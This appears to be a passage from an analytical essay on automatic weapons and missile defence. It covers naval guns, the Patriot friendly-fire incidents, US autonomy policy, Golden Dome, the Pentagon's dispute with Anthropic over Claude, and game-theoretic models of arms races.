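Patriot entered service in the 1980s as a defence against aircraft, and the army later adapted it to shoot down ballistic missiles, which fall towards their targets at several times the speed of sound. Crews have generally used the automatic mode for ballistic missiles and kept approval for aircraft. This fits the third premise well, since the defenders automated where they had the least time. It also meant that Patriot could fire on an aircraft without the crew's approval if it misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, a risk that mattered in 2003.

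### Mortar shells and anti-tank rockets

In May 2004, the US Army asked for a quick way to stop the rockets and mortar shells landing on its bases in Iraq. Engineers put a Phalanx, a navy gun system, on a trailer with a generator, tested it that November and sent the first systems to Iraq in 2005. The navy's solid tungsten rounds could have fallen on people in Baghdad, so the land version fires shells that self-destruct in the air if they miss.

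Tanks have even less time. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union fitted some of its marines' tanks with Drozd, an active protection system that fires at incoming rockets, but later replaced it with explosive armour. Israel's Trophy system, which first stopped a rocket in combat in 2011, calculates whether a rocket will hit the vehicle and ignores those that will miss. The rocket in the previous section arrived in a third of a second, too fast for anyone in the tank to approve or veto the interception. The crew does decide when to switch the system on, which can be difficult because an interception may injure soldiers walking beside the tank.

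Active protection systems support the third premise most clearly, but they are also the narrowest case, because they act only a short distance from the vehicle and only against something already flying at it.

### How missile designers responded

Designers made missiles harder to stop by flying them lower and faster, making them turn as they approached the target, and firing more of them together. Only some of these changes were responses to automatic guns. The Exocet, which was in service before Phalanx, flew low to hide from radar in general. The Soviet Union built large supersonic missiles to get past all of a carrier group's defences, including its fighter aircraft.

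Some upgrades to missile defences can be traced to advances in missiles. The Soviet Moskit, which NATO called Sunburn, flew low at more than twice the speed of sound. In 1988 the US Navy introduced an improved Phalanx with a better radar, more ammunition and a faster computer, partly to deal with supersonic missiles. A later version received a new computer to deal with manoeuvring missiles.

Guns struggle to hit missiles that manoeuvre. Phalanx rounds leave the barrel at about 1,100 metres per second, so they need at least 1.4 seconds to reach a missile 1,500 metres away. In that time, a missile turning with a sideways acceleration of ten times gravity moves about 90 metres off its original course. At a range of 500 metres, it moves only about 10 metres before the rounds arrive. The gun therefore becomes accurate only when the missile is so close that it may still hit the ship even if badly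 damaged.

Salvos create a different problem, because Goalkeeper's search radar can follow 18 targets at once but its gun can shoot at only one. If a second missile flying at twice the speed of sound follows one second behind the first, it will have crossed more than 40% of the firing zone before the gun is free.

Navies responded partly by intercepting missiles farther from the ship. SeaRAM keeps Phalanx's sensors but replaces its gun with short-range guided missiles, which reach further and can correct their own course. The added distance gives the crew more time, though a navy can also use that time to fire at more targets.

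One upgrade gave the crew more to do, even as the missiles Phalanx was built to stop were getting faster. In 1999, the US Navy added an infrared camera so that Phalanx could shoot at small boats and slow aircraft, which operators could identify by eye. Operators have time to look at an approaching boat, and they need to because it may well be a fishing boat.

### The Stark and the Vincennes

On May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently mistaking it for a legitimate target. Both hit, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21. The crew had been tracking the jet but did not expect an attack. The ship's Phalanx was on standby, and nobody had armed the launchers for chaff and other decoys.

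Automatic mode might have saved the ship, but the gun sat towards the stern, and the superstructure may have blocked its view of missiles coming from ahead. There were also reasons not to leave the gun in automatic, since Iraq was not an enemy and the Gulf was full of aircraft. The captain based his choice of mode on a wrong prediction about whether anyone would attack.

Afterwards, the US Navy encouraged captains in the Gulf to defend themselves sooner. On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles. All 290 people on board died.

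Captain Will Rogers, not Aegis, made the decision to fire, about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, according to the navy's investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988). The system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, and the crew had received its civilian identification code, but several people reported that it was descending towards the ship. Fogarty's team thought that stress, and unconscious distortion of the data by a crew that had come to expect an attack, had probably played a major part in these false reports.

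Three minutes and 40 seconds is several times the window for the slower missile in the previous section's example, but having a human make the decision did not save the airliner. Automation might not have saved it either. A system set to fire only at low, fast missiles would have ignored an airliner climbing through several thousand metres, but one set to fire at any unidentified aircraft from Bandar Abbas could have shot it down sooner.

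### Two decisions on the same day

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards a group of allied ships. The battleship Missouri launched chaff to confuse the missiles. The frigate Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, fired at the chaff instead, and four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

The British destroyer Gloucester stopped a missile attack with Sea Dart missiles after an officer decided to fire. The psychologist Gary Klein describes in *Sources of Power* (1998) how Michael Riley, the ship's air defence officer, saw a radar dot that could have been an American A-6 aircraft returning from a mission. It was about the right size and speed, and A-6s had been flying over the area for days. Riley felt almost immediately that it was a missile, but he waited for an altitude reading, which was lower than an A-6 would normally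 fly. The decision took about a minute and a half. Riley was right, though he could not explain at first how he had known.

On the evening of 25 February 1991, a Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery should have engaged it but never fired. The US General Accounting Office found in 1992 that a small rounding error had built up over about 100 hours of running and put the battery's clock off by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. The software never showed the crew a target, so they had nothing to approve or veto.

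### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On March 23, 2003, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed the missile was heading for them and fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

Britain's board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. Poor communications made it hard for the battery to check what other units saw. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew's training had concentrated more on recognising threats and reacting quickly than on false alarms.

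One or two nights after the shootdown (accounts differ), the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, and destroyed the radar with a missile. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, whose crew survived.

On April 2, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In Scharre's account, the radar had produced a false ballistic missile track, possibly because several Patriot radars were interfering with one another. An officer, who had not yet decided to fire, ordered the launchers to be ready in case the threat was real. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

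The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the shootdowns and reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach might have suited an attack by many missiles, but in this war allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

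John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, came to a similar conclusion in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He blamed uncritical trust in automation, but also an army that expected people with little training to supervise a complicated machine. This is consistent with the experiments in the previous section, in which cadets mostly resisted wrong advice, because the cadets had practised the task themselves and no missile appeared to be heading for them.

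More automation might have helped the Sheffield and the Stark, but less automation would have spared the F/A-18. The Tornado's crew died because the person who decided to fire relied on the machine's classification. Defenders who automate to save time can also kill their own people, and the number killed depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft are nearby.

### The Red Sea since 2023

In late 2023, the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began firing drones and missiles towards Israel and at ships in the Red Sea. On October 19, the American destroyer Carney fought off drones and cruise missiles for about ten hours. The Houthis later became the first to use ballistic missiles against ships in combat.

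Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US naval forces in the region, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that a captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at one of these ballistic missiles. That is close to the 9.5 seconds calculated earlier for the faster sea-skimming missile. Captains still made the decision themselves, so a navy can evidently keep human approval with a window this short, at least when the crew expects attacks and has rehearsed its response.

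By January 2025, the US Navy had fired about 200 long-range Standard Missiles and 160 rounds from its ships' main guns at Houthi weapons, and had rarely needed the short-range Phalanx. On January 30, 2024, however, a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. At 300 metres per second, the missile would have hit the ship in about five seconds.

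Friendly fire remained a problem. In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone that it had failed to identify, and both missed because of technical faults. On December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman, mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely. As on the Vincennes, a person with a capable combat system had decided to fire at the wrong aircraft. The navy's investigation, released a year later, criticised the captain's decision, but also found problems with the identification equipment and with how the ships had trained together.

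### How common these systems are

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 report by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems. Scharre and others had previously counted about 30 countries with defensive weapons that fire under human supervision. The difference probably comes more from what each count included than from a sudden spread of these weapons.

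The SIPRI figure is nine years old and predates Turkey's Gökdeniz naval gun, which entered service in 2019, Poland's OSU-35K, which followed in 2022, and Ukraine's use of automated gun turrets against drones. It also counts every country that has such a system, whether or not its crews use the automatic mode, so it is evidence that defenders buy automation but not that they have stopped approving shots.

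### The American exemption

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive exempts this kind of defence from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. The exemption covers weapons that an operator supervises and that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", the two situations in the first premise.

To be exempt, a weapon must provide local defence and select only "materiel targets", such as missiles, drones or vehicles, so a gun that selects people does not qualify. An exempt weapon must still go through testing and the ordinary approval process, and officials must record why they think the exemption applies. A system designed to fire without supervision would need the senior review even if it defended a ship.

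The original directive, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and amended in May 2017, had a narrower exemption, for the local defence of bases and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 version also covers networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects, and the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. This last addition weakens the original justification. Hundreds of people may die if a destroyer's crew has to wait for approval to fire at an approaching missile. The same delay in defending an uncrewed boat may lose only the boat, while a mistaken shot could still kill the crew of a friendly aircraft.

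Weapons outside the exemption are not illegal, but they have to pass the senior review. American policy does not prohibit developing or using fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). According to Just Security's analysis, the directive shows that the US military does not currently authorise any for offensive use, although the Pentagon has not directly said so.

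The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025 and has not published the update due by September 3, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update, also requires a review of the directive every year. The memorandum calls for military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That could mean vetoing a shot before it is fired or switching the system off after a mistake.

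A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the defence secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The House of Representatives' draft defence bill would also order an update, according to the Arms Control Association. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain its reasons. Congress should therefore learn of a change even if the public does not.

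## What the comparison with missile defence does and does not show

People compare autonomous weapons with missile defence to make two different arguments. The first is that missiles became too fast for human approval, so navies let guns fire by themselves, and defenders against other fast weapons will do the same. The second is that missiles and missile defences drove each other's growth during the Cold War, so autonomous weapons and automated defences will too.

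A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the other. The superpowers built thousands of extra nuclear warheads in the 1960s and 1970s, but people still decided whether to launch them. Warships have carried automatic guns for more than forty years, although many changes in missile design had little to do with those guns.

### Why automatic guns have been tolerable

Speed gave navies a reason to automate, but a ship's gun in automatic mode also tends to meet five conditions that make it tolerable. It shoots at missiles, not people. On the open ocean, hardly anything harmless flies low and fast towards a warship. The gun's range is only a few kilometres. Crews switch the mode on when they expect an attack and can switch it off again.

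Scharre told Harvard International Review that all the weapons that had so far fired without human approval were defensive and had a human supervisor who could stop them. Israel's Harpy, which hunts radars, looks like an exception. Automatic systems can kill the wrong people when one of the conditions for using them safely fails. In 2003, Patriot crews could switch off automatic mode, but the sky over Iraq was full of allied aircraft.

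The table compares the ship's gun with four other weapons that someone might want to automate.

| Weapon | Too fast for human approval? | Targets | Innocent lookalikes | Area and duration | Can someone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun at sea | Yes, against fast missiles | Missiles | Few | A few km, during an alert | Yes |
| Gun against drones over a city | Only if many arrive at once | Drones | Many | A few km, perhaps every night | Yes |
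| Border gun | No | People | Many | A few km, permanently | Yes |
| Swarm hunting missile launchers | Rarely | Vehicles and their crews | Many | Thousands of square km, for hours | Only with a radio link |
| Fighter in a dogfight | Yes | Aircraft, often with a pilot | Few, once the fight has begun | Tens of km, for minutes | Only with a radio link |

### Changing the conditions

An automatic gun on a city roof that shoots down attack drones resembles missile defence in that its targets are objects rather than people and its crew can switch it off. But the sky over a city also contains helicopters, hobbyists' drones and airliners, and whatever the gun fires or hits falls on the city. The operator has more time than at sea. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover 5 km, so an operator who needs five seconds per target could approve at most 20 interceptions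 in that time.

If the authorities ground all other aircraft over the city during an alert, anything still flying is probably hostile, and automatic mode becomes nearly as easy to justify as it is at sea. This holds only until a rescue helicopter or other friendly aircraft has to take off.

A gun that guards a border against people does not need to react as fast as a missile defence. Someone running at 5 metres per second needs more than three minutes to cover a kilometre, which gives an operator enough time to look. The operator also has more to work out, because the runner might be a soldier, a smuggler, a refugee or someone trying to surrender. The South Korean company DoDAAM designed its Super aEgis II gun turret to fire by itself, but its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that every customer had asked for safeguards. An operator therefore has to unlock the turret and approve the shot.

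A swarm of drones that hunts for missile launchers differs more from missile defence. Commanders have an obvious reason to want one, since destroying a launcher with six missiles on board saves having to intercept all six. But a missile defence system can identify an incoming missile by its behaviour, and has too little time before the missile arrives to wait for human approval. A swarm can't identify a lorry parked under trees as a launcher in that way, and the parked lorry imposes no such deadline.

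In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but the US Air Force's survey of the war could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Many of the vehicles they hit were probably decoys, or tanker trucks that looked the same as launchers on infrared and radar.

A gun with a range of 2 km covers about 13 square kilometres, whereas a swarm that searches a box 50 km on each side covers 2,500. The swarm can still have little time, because launchers often drive away within minutes of firing. But if the radio link works, waiting a few seconds for human approval will rarely decide whether the launcher escapes. If the enemy jams the link, the reason for autonomy is the loss of contact with the human operator rather than speed.

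A dogfight is closer to missile defence. In a 2020 trial run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated combat, although the program received its opponent's exact position from the simulator. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* cites Scharre's observation that such programs can fly manoeuvres a human pilot could not physically withstand. Anyone who had to approve each shot by radio would probably lose to such a program.

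But a controller can decide that an aircraft is hostile before the fight starts and leave the flying and shooting to the machine, which would make it a semi-autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms. Speed is therefore a reason to hand over the manoeuvring but not the choice of enemy, at least until several friendly and hostile aircraft are circling each other and the machine has to keep track of which is which.

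The comparison about automation works fairly well for the city gun, partly for the dogfight, and badly for the other two. A good reply is that the five conditions explain why people tolerate automatic guns, whereas the argument from speed predicts what states will do under pressure, whether or not people find it tolerable. DoDAAM's customers were not choosing between human approval and defeat, but a government that is losing a war might accept a swarm that mistakes tanker trucks for launchers.

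### Missile defence and multiple warheads

The comparison about rivalry comes mostly from the history of nuclear missiles. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union began building interceptors around Moscow to destroy incoming American warheads, and the United States worked on a system of its own. Critics feared that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more warheads. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, described this "action-reaction phenomenon" in a speech in September 1967. In the same speech, he announced that the United States would build a limited defence anyway, supposedly against China.

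Suppose the defender has 100 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead, and the attacker has 150 single-warhead missiles. Fifty warheads get through. If the attacker puts three warheads on every missile, 350 get through, and the defender needs another 300 interceptors to get back to 50. A cautious attacker will assume that the defence works better than it probably does, so even a poor defence can prompt a large response.

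Multiple independently targetable warheads, known as MIRVs, separate from one missile and fly to different targets. The United States first deployed them in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the middle of the decade. The number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s, although the number of missiles barely changed. MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first, since one missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos.

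In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each of them two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. Since neither country could protect itself against a large attack, neither needed extra warheads to be sure of getting through the other's defences. The United States completed its site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months. Russia still has interceptors around Moscow.

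The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002 so that it could build a defence against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. Russia appeared to be reacting when it renounced START II the next day, although that agreement, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, had never taken effect. Both countries still cut their deployed strategic warheads by about two thirds, as their presidents had agreed only weeks before the withdrawal.

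### How far the superpowers were reacting to each other

Historians disagree about how much of the Cold War build-up was a reaction to the other side. American officials did cite the interceptors around Moscow as a reason for MIRVs. They also worried about a network of Soviet sites near Tallinn, which turned out to be a defence against aircraft.

Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) describes motives other than countering missile defence. Engineers had a promising technology, the air force and navy wanted to cover more targets, and McNamara could use the extra warheads as an argument against building more missiles. The United States also kept deploying MIRVs after the 1972 treaty limited the Soviet Union to 200 interceptors, which suggests that they were not purely a response to missile defence. A supporter of the action-reaction theory could answer that the missiles were already in production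 and provided insurance in case the treaty collapsed.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the theory more broadly in 1974. He showed that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers made in the 1960s were mostly too low, whereas they should have been too high if exaggerated fears had driven the build-up. On the Soviet side, John Hines and colleagues interviewed former officials around the end of the Cold War and found that a powerful arms industry had produced weapons the armed forces had not asked for.

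The reaction was probably real, but it was slow and mixed up with domestic politics. This history also does not establish the fourth premise, that one side's automation gives the other side reason to automate. The superpowers responded to missile defences by adding warheads, not by reducing human control over launching them. An attacker can add warheads and decoys without automating any decision to fire.

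### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a missile defence, now called Golden Dome, to protect the United States against attacks from any country, including Russia and China. In September 2026, the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, described a narrower first aim, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon plans to connect existing defences by 2028 so that they can stop a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". A second stage with newer technology would follow by 2035. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fulfilled Trump's whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

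The most controversial part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, which could hit missiles soon after launch. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so at any moment most of the fleet would be too far from any given launch site to intercept a missile. Wilkins (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, cites an American Physical Society report estimating that stopping one modern solid-fuel missile could require at least 1,600 interceptors.

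Wilkins multiplies this by 750 Russian and Chinese missiles to get 1.2 million interceptors. That is probably too many, because missiles launched thousands of kilometres apart would face different parts of the same fleet. But if the missiles took off together from one area, the multiplication would be roughly right, and the attacker could add missiles far more cheaply than the defender could add interceptors.

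Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. Even a limited strike could involve a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades but has not yet shown that it can intercept a single warhead in the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

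Russia or China could have reason to respond even to an inadequate American missile defence, because they have to plan for what the system might become and for an American first strike. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 270 of them. A defence that could never stop 300 warheads might stop the remaining 30, a weakened response that strategists call "ragged retaliation". A defence that looks inadequate on its own can therefore seem threatening when its owner also has a large nuclear force.

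In May 2025, Russia and China jointly called the plan "deeply destabilizing". Both were already building weapons that could get past missile defences. Vladimir Putin unveiled several in 2018, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a hypersonic glider, and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Soviet engineers had begun work on such a glider in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan was planning defences in space.

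China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020, by the Pentagon's estimate, and about 600 by 2025. American missile defence is one plausible reason for the increase, but so is fear of American conventional weapons, and the Chinese government has said little about its reasons. Golden Dome cannot have caused growth that came before it, though it may encourage more.

### Telling defensive automation from offensive automation

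A rule that allowed automation only for defence would be attractive if people could tell which automation was defensive. Kallenborn points out in *Swords and Shields* that an automatic defence may also protect an invading army from the people it is invading. An active protection system, for example, protects a tank when it is attacking as well as when it is defending.

Missile defence equipment can often be used for attack as well. The US Navy's SM-6 missile can intercept aircraft and missiles and can also hit ships. The American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland use a type of launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships, and Russia has long complained that the sites could fire them too.

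Software makes the change even easier. A radar that tracks a mortar shell can calculate where the shell came from and where it will land. An army can use this information to warn its troops, shoot down the shell or fire back at the mortar. If a computer already fires at shells automatically, letting it fire at the mortar too might require only a new connection to the artillery and more code. But the targets would then include people several kilometres away, perhaps next to a school.

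Physical limits are more reassuring, because an active protection system cannot attack anything far from its vehicle, whatever its software. Kallenborn also argues that defenders can more easily control their surroundings, which helps because autonomous weapons may fail in conditions their training data did not cover.

The ABM Treaty relied on physical limits that each side could check with satellites. It banned mobile and space-based defences and restricted where each side could put large radars. Even so, the Soviet Union built a radar at a prohibited site near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and admitted the violation only in 1989. Satellites cannot show whether a weapon is set to require an operator's approval before it fires.

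Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors would be harder to classify as offensive or defensive than a gun on a ship. They would constantly pass over other countries, and an interceptor that can hit an accelerating missile could probably hit a satellite, which follows a more predictable path. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

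### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Missile defence was also a test case in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

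During the negotiations, Under Secretary Emil Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to stop a missile attack on the United States. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dated the exchange to early December and said it concerned hypersonic missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) described a meeting in January and a question about an intercontinental ballistic missile. In both accounts, people on the government's side said Amodei had suggested contacting Anthropic during the attack.

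Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defence. Michael later swore in a court declaration that the company's leaders had said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Missile defence was therefore the test case, as reported, but the two sides still disagree about Amodei's answer.

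Michael and Anthropic may not have disagreed about missile defence itself. In Michael's account, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Anthropic offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm. Michael replied that exceptions would not work because nobody could predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. He also wanted a partner who would not "wig out in the middle".

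Michael's main example was a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond. A human operator might not be able to tell what to shoot at, and Michael thought the risk of letting a machine decide was low because the interception would happen in space. He told Pirate Wires, an online publication, that AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys and choose which weapon to use, and that stationing people in orbit to do this was impractical.

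The operator could sit on the ground, though, since a radio signal reaches low orbit in a fraction of a second. Ninety seconds is also much longer than the 9 to 15 seconds that American captains had in the Red Sea, but the machines may use most of it. If the sensors and computers take 20 seconds and the interceptor flies for 60, the operator has 10. That may be enough to approve a shot, but not to find out whether a rocket that has just taken off is carrying a warhead or a satellite. China launches dozens of satellite rockets a year, so the system would need advance notice of those launches. It is unclear why this task would need a general-purpose model like Claude, given that Phalanx and Aegis have fired automatically for decades without one.

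In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. Amodei objected that current AI systems were not reliable enough and that proper guardrails did not yet exist. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon improve the systems' reliability, but Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted.

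On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The district court ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation. It found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model the military had already deployed, which weakens the fear that the company could disable Claude during a battle.

An appeals court nevertheless upheld a separate exclusion in September, under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority pointed to Anthropic's control over the training of each new version, which the military would eventually need. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

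The two sides' deepest disagreement was about whether missile defence can be treated as a separate category. "There is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive", Michael wrote in an email quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). That is often true of missiles and launchers, but the Pentagon's own exemption for supervised defences relies on a similar distinction, based on what the weapon shoots at, what it protects and whether an operator can intervene.

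A contract could use the same tests without calling any weapon defensive. A contract that also covers weapons nobody has invented yet would be harder to write, which was Michael's better objection.

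## When automating is the best reply to a rival's automation

The fourth premise is that one side's automation gives the other side reason to automate. The history of nuclear missiles does not settle whether this is true, but we can test the reasoning by asking what a sensible government would do once its rival had let machines decide when to fire.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that the security dilemma can push states into competition even when all of them would be happy to leave things as they are. The dilemma arises because the measures a state takes to protect itself often threaten other states. Jervis contrasts a homeowner, who can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding neighbours, with Britain, which once needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size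 could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its trade, whatever the British intended.

Making Germany less safe does not obviously hurt Britain, since a weaker rival may be easier to deter. The harm would come from Germany's response, but Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, points out a gap in Jervis's account. If Germany builds ships in reply, Britain is less safe than it was just after its own build-up, but not necessarily less safe than before the competition began.

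The argument from speed has the same gap to fill. If both sides automate and the balance between them ends up where it started, neither is worse off unless something else has got worse, such as the risk of accidents or the leaders' ability to stop the fighting. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* offers a precedent from the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly out of fear of French work on poison gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered more although neither army gained a significant advantage.

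Jervis thinks the strength of the dilemma depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. Suppose a state can offset every $100 its rival spends on attack with $50 of defences, and the rival then needs only $25 to restore its own position. If the replies keep halving, total spending levels off at about $200. If each reply has to be 50% larger than the last, the build-up continues until one side runs out of money.

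It also matters whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If they do, a state can protect itself without alarming others, and governments that want only safety can recognise each other. Jervis combines the two questions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defence looks like attack | The most dangerous world: states can protect themselves only by threatening others | A milder dilemma, and the closest match to most of history |
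| Defence looks different | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed, though others get some warning | The safest world |

An automatic gun on a ship or base falls near the safest of the four situations Jervis describes. He counts a weapon as purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's territory. A swarm that hunts for missile launchers deep inside another country does not meet that definition. It would also depend on surprise, which Jervis considers typical of offensive weapons.

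It is harder to say whether automation favours attack or defence overall. *Swords and Shields* suggests that defensive autonomous weapons will probably be cheaper than offensive ones, because they do not have to move and can be designed for familiar ground. But replacing soldiers with machines may also make wars easier to start. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. It finds that they do best when defence is much stronger and worst somewhere in the middle, so a shift towards attack does not always leave them worse off.

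### Three games

Suppose two rival states each choose between human approval (H) and automatic fire (A). The table gives illustrative numbers for how good each outcome is for a state.

| Game | Both choose H | Only one chooses A | Both choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 4 for the one that automates, 1 for the other | 2 each |
| Stag hunt | 3 each | 2.5 for the one that automates, 1 for the other | 2 each |
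| Pure protection | 3 each | 4 for the one that automates, 3 for the other | 4 each |

The argument from speed is strongest when the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Automating raises a state's score from 3 to 4 if its rival keeps human approval, and from 1 to 2 if the rival automates. Each state therefore automates regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both score 2 when they could have scored 3 by keeping human approval.

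That reasoning assumes that the two sides choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose every year, and each keeps human approval until it catches the other automating, then automates for good. A side that cheats gains one point a year until it is caught and loses one point a year afterwards. If the other side notices after a year, restraint is the better choice as long as the rivalry has at least a 50% chance of continuing from each year to the next. If noticing takes two years, the chance has to be at least 71%, and if it takes ten years, 93%. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain for a software setting than for a battleship, which is much easier for a rival to detect.

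The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together, unless one of them runs off after a rabbit. In this version the machines have poor judgement, so a state that automates alone is faster but also shoots at the wrong things, and its payoff is only 2.5. It would rather keep human approval as long as its rival does. If the rival automates, the state does too, because it prefers a payoff of 2 to 1.

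Restraint by both sides is then stable, but so is automation by both sides, and the outcome depends on how much the states trust each other. With these numbers, a state should keep human approval only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If a state that keeps human approval while its rival automates gets a payoff of 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold falls to one half.

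Jervis considers the fear of ending up in that position the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does instead of having to guess. A navy may want a gun with an automatic mode because its rival has one, but since a crew can change the mode within minutes, the navy can leave it off until an attack seems likely.

In the pure protection game, automation helps its owner and harms nobody else. Active protection systems on tanks come close, at least if neither side plans an invasion. Both sides automate and both are better off. (The numbers leave out anyone who is not a player, such as the passengers of an airliner.)

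In two of these games, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and pure protection, a state gains a point by automating whether or not its rival has. Matching automation in the strict sense, where a state that would have kept human approval gives it up because its rival did, happens only in the stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. So if two rivals are both automating, that does not show that either is reacting to the other. Evidence that one held back until the other automated would be stronger.

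### Which game are they playing?

The weapon's range matters most for distinguishing pure protection from the other two games. If one side's automatic weapons can reach the other side's forces or territory, the side that holds back from automating probably loses something.

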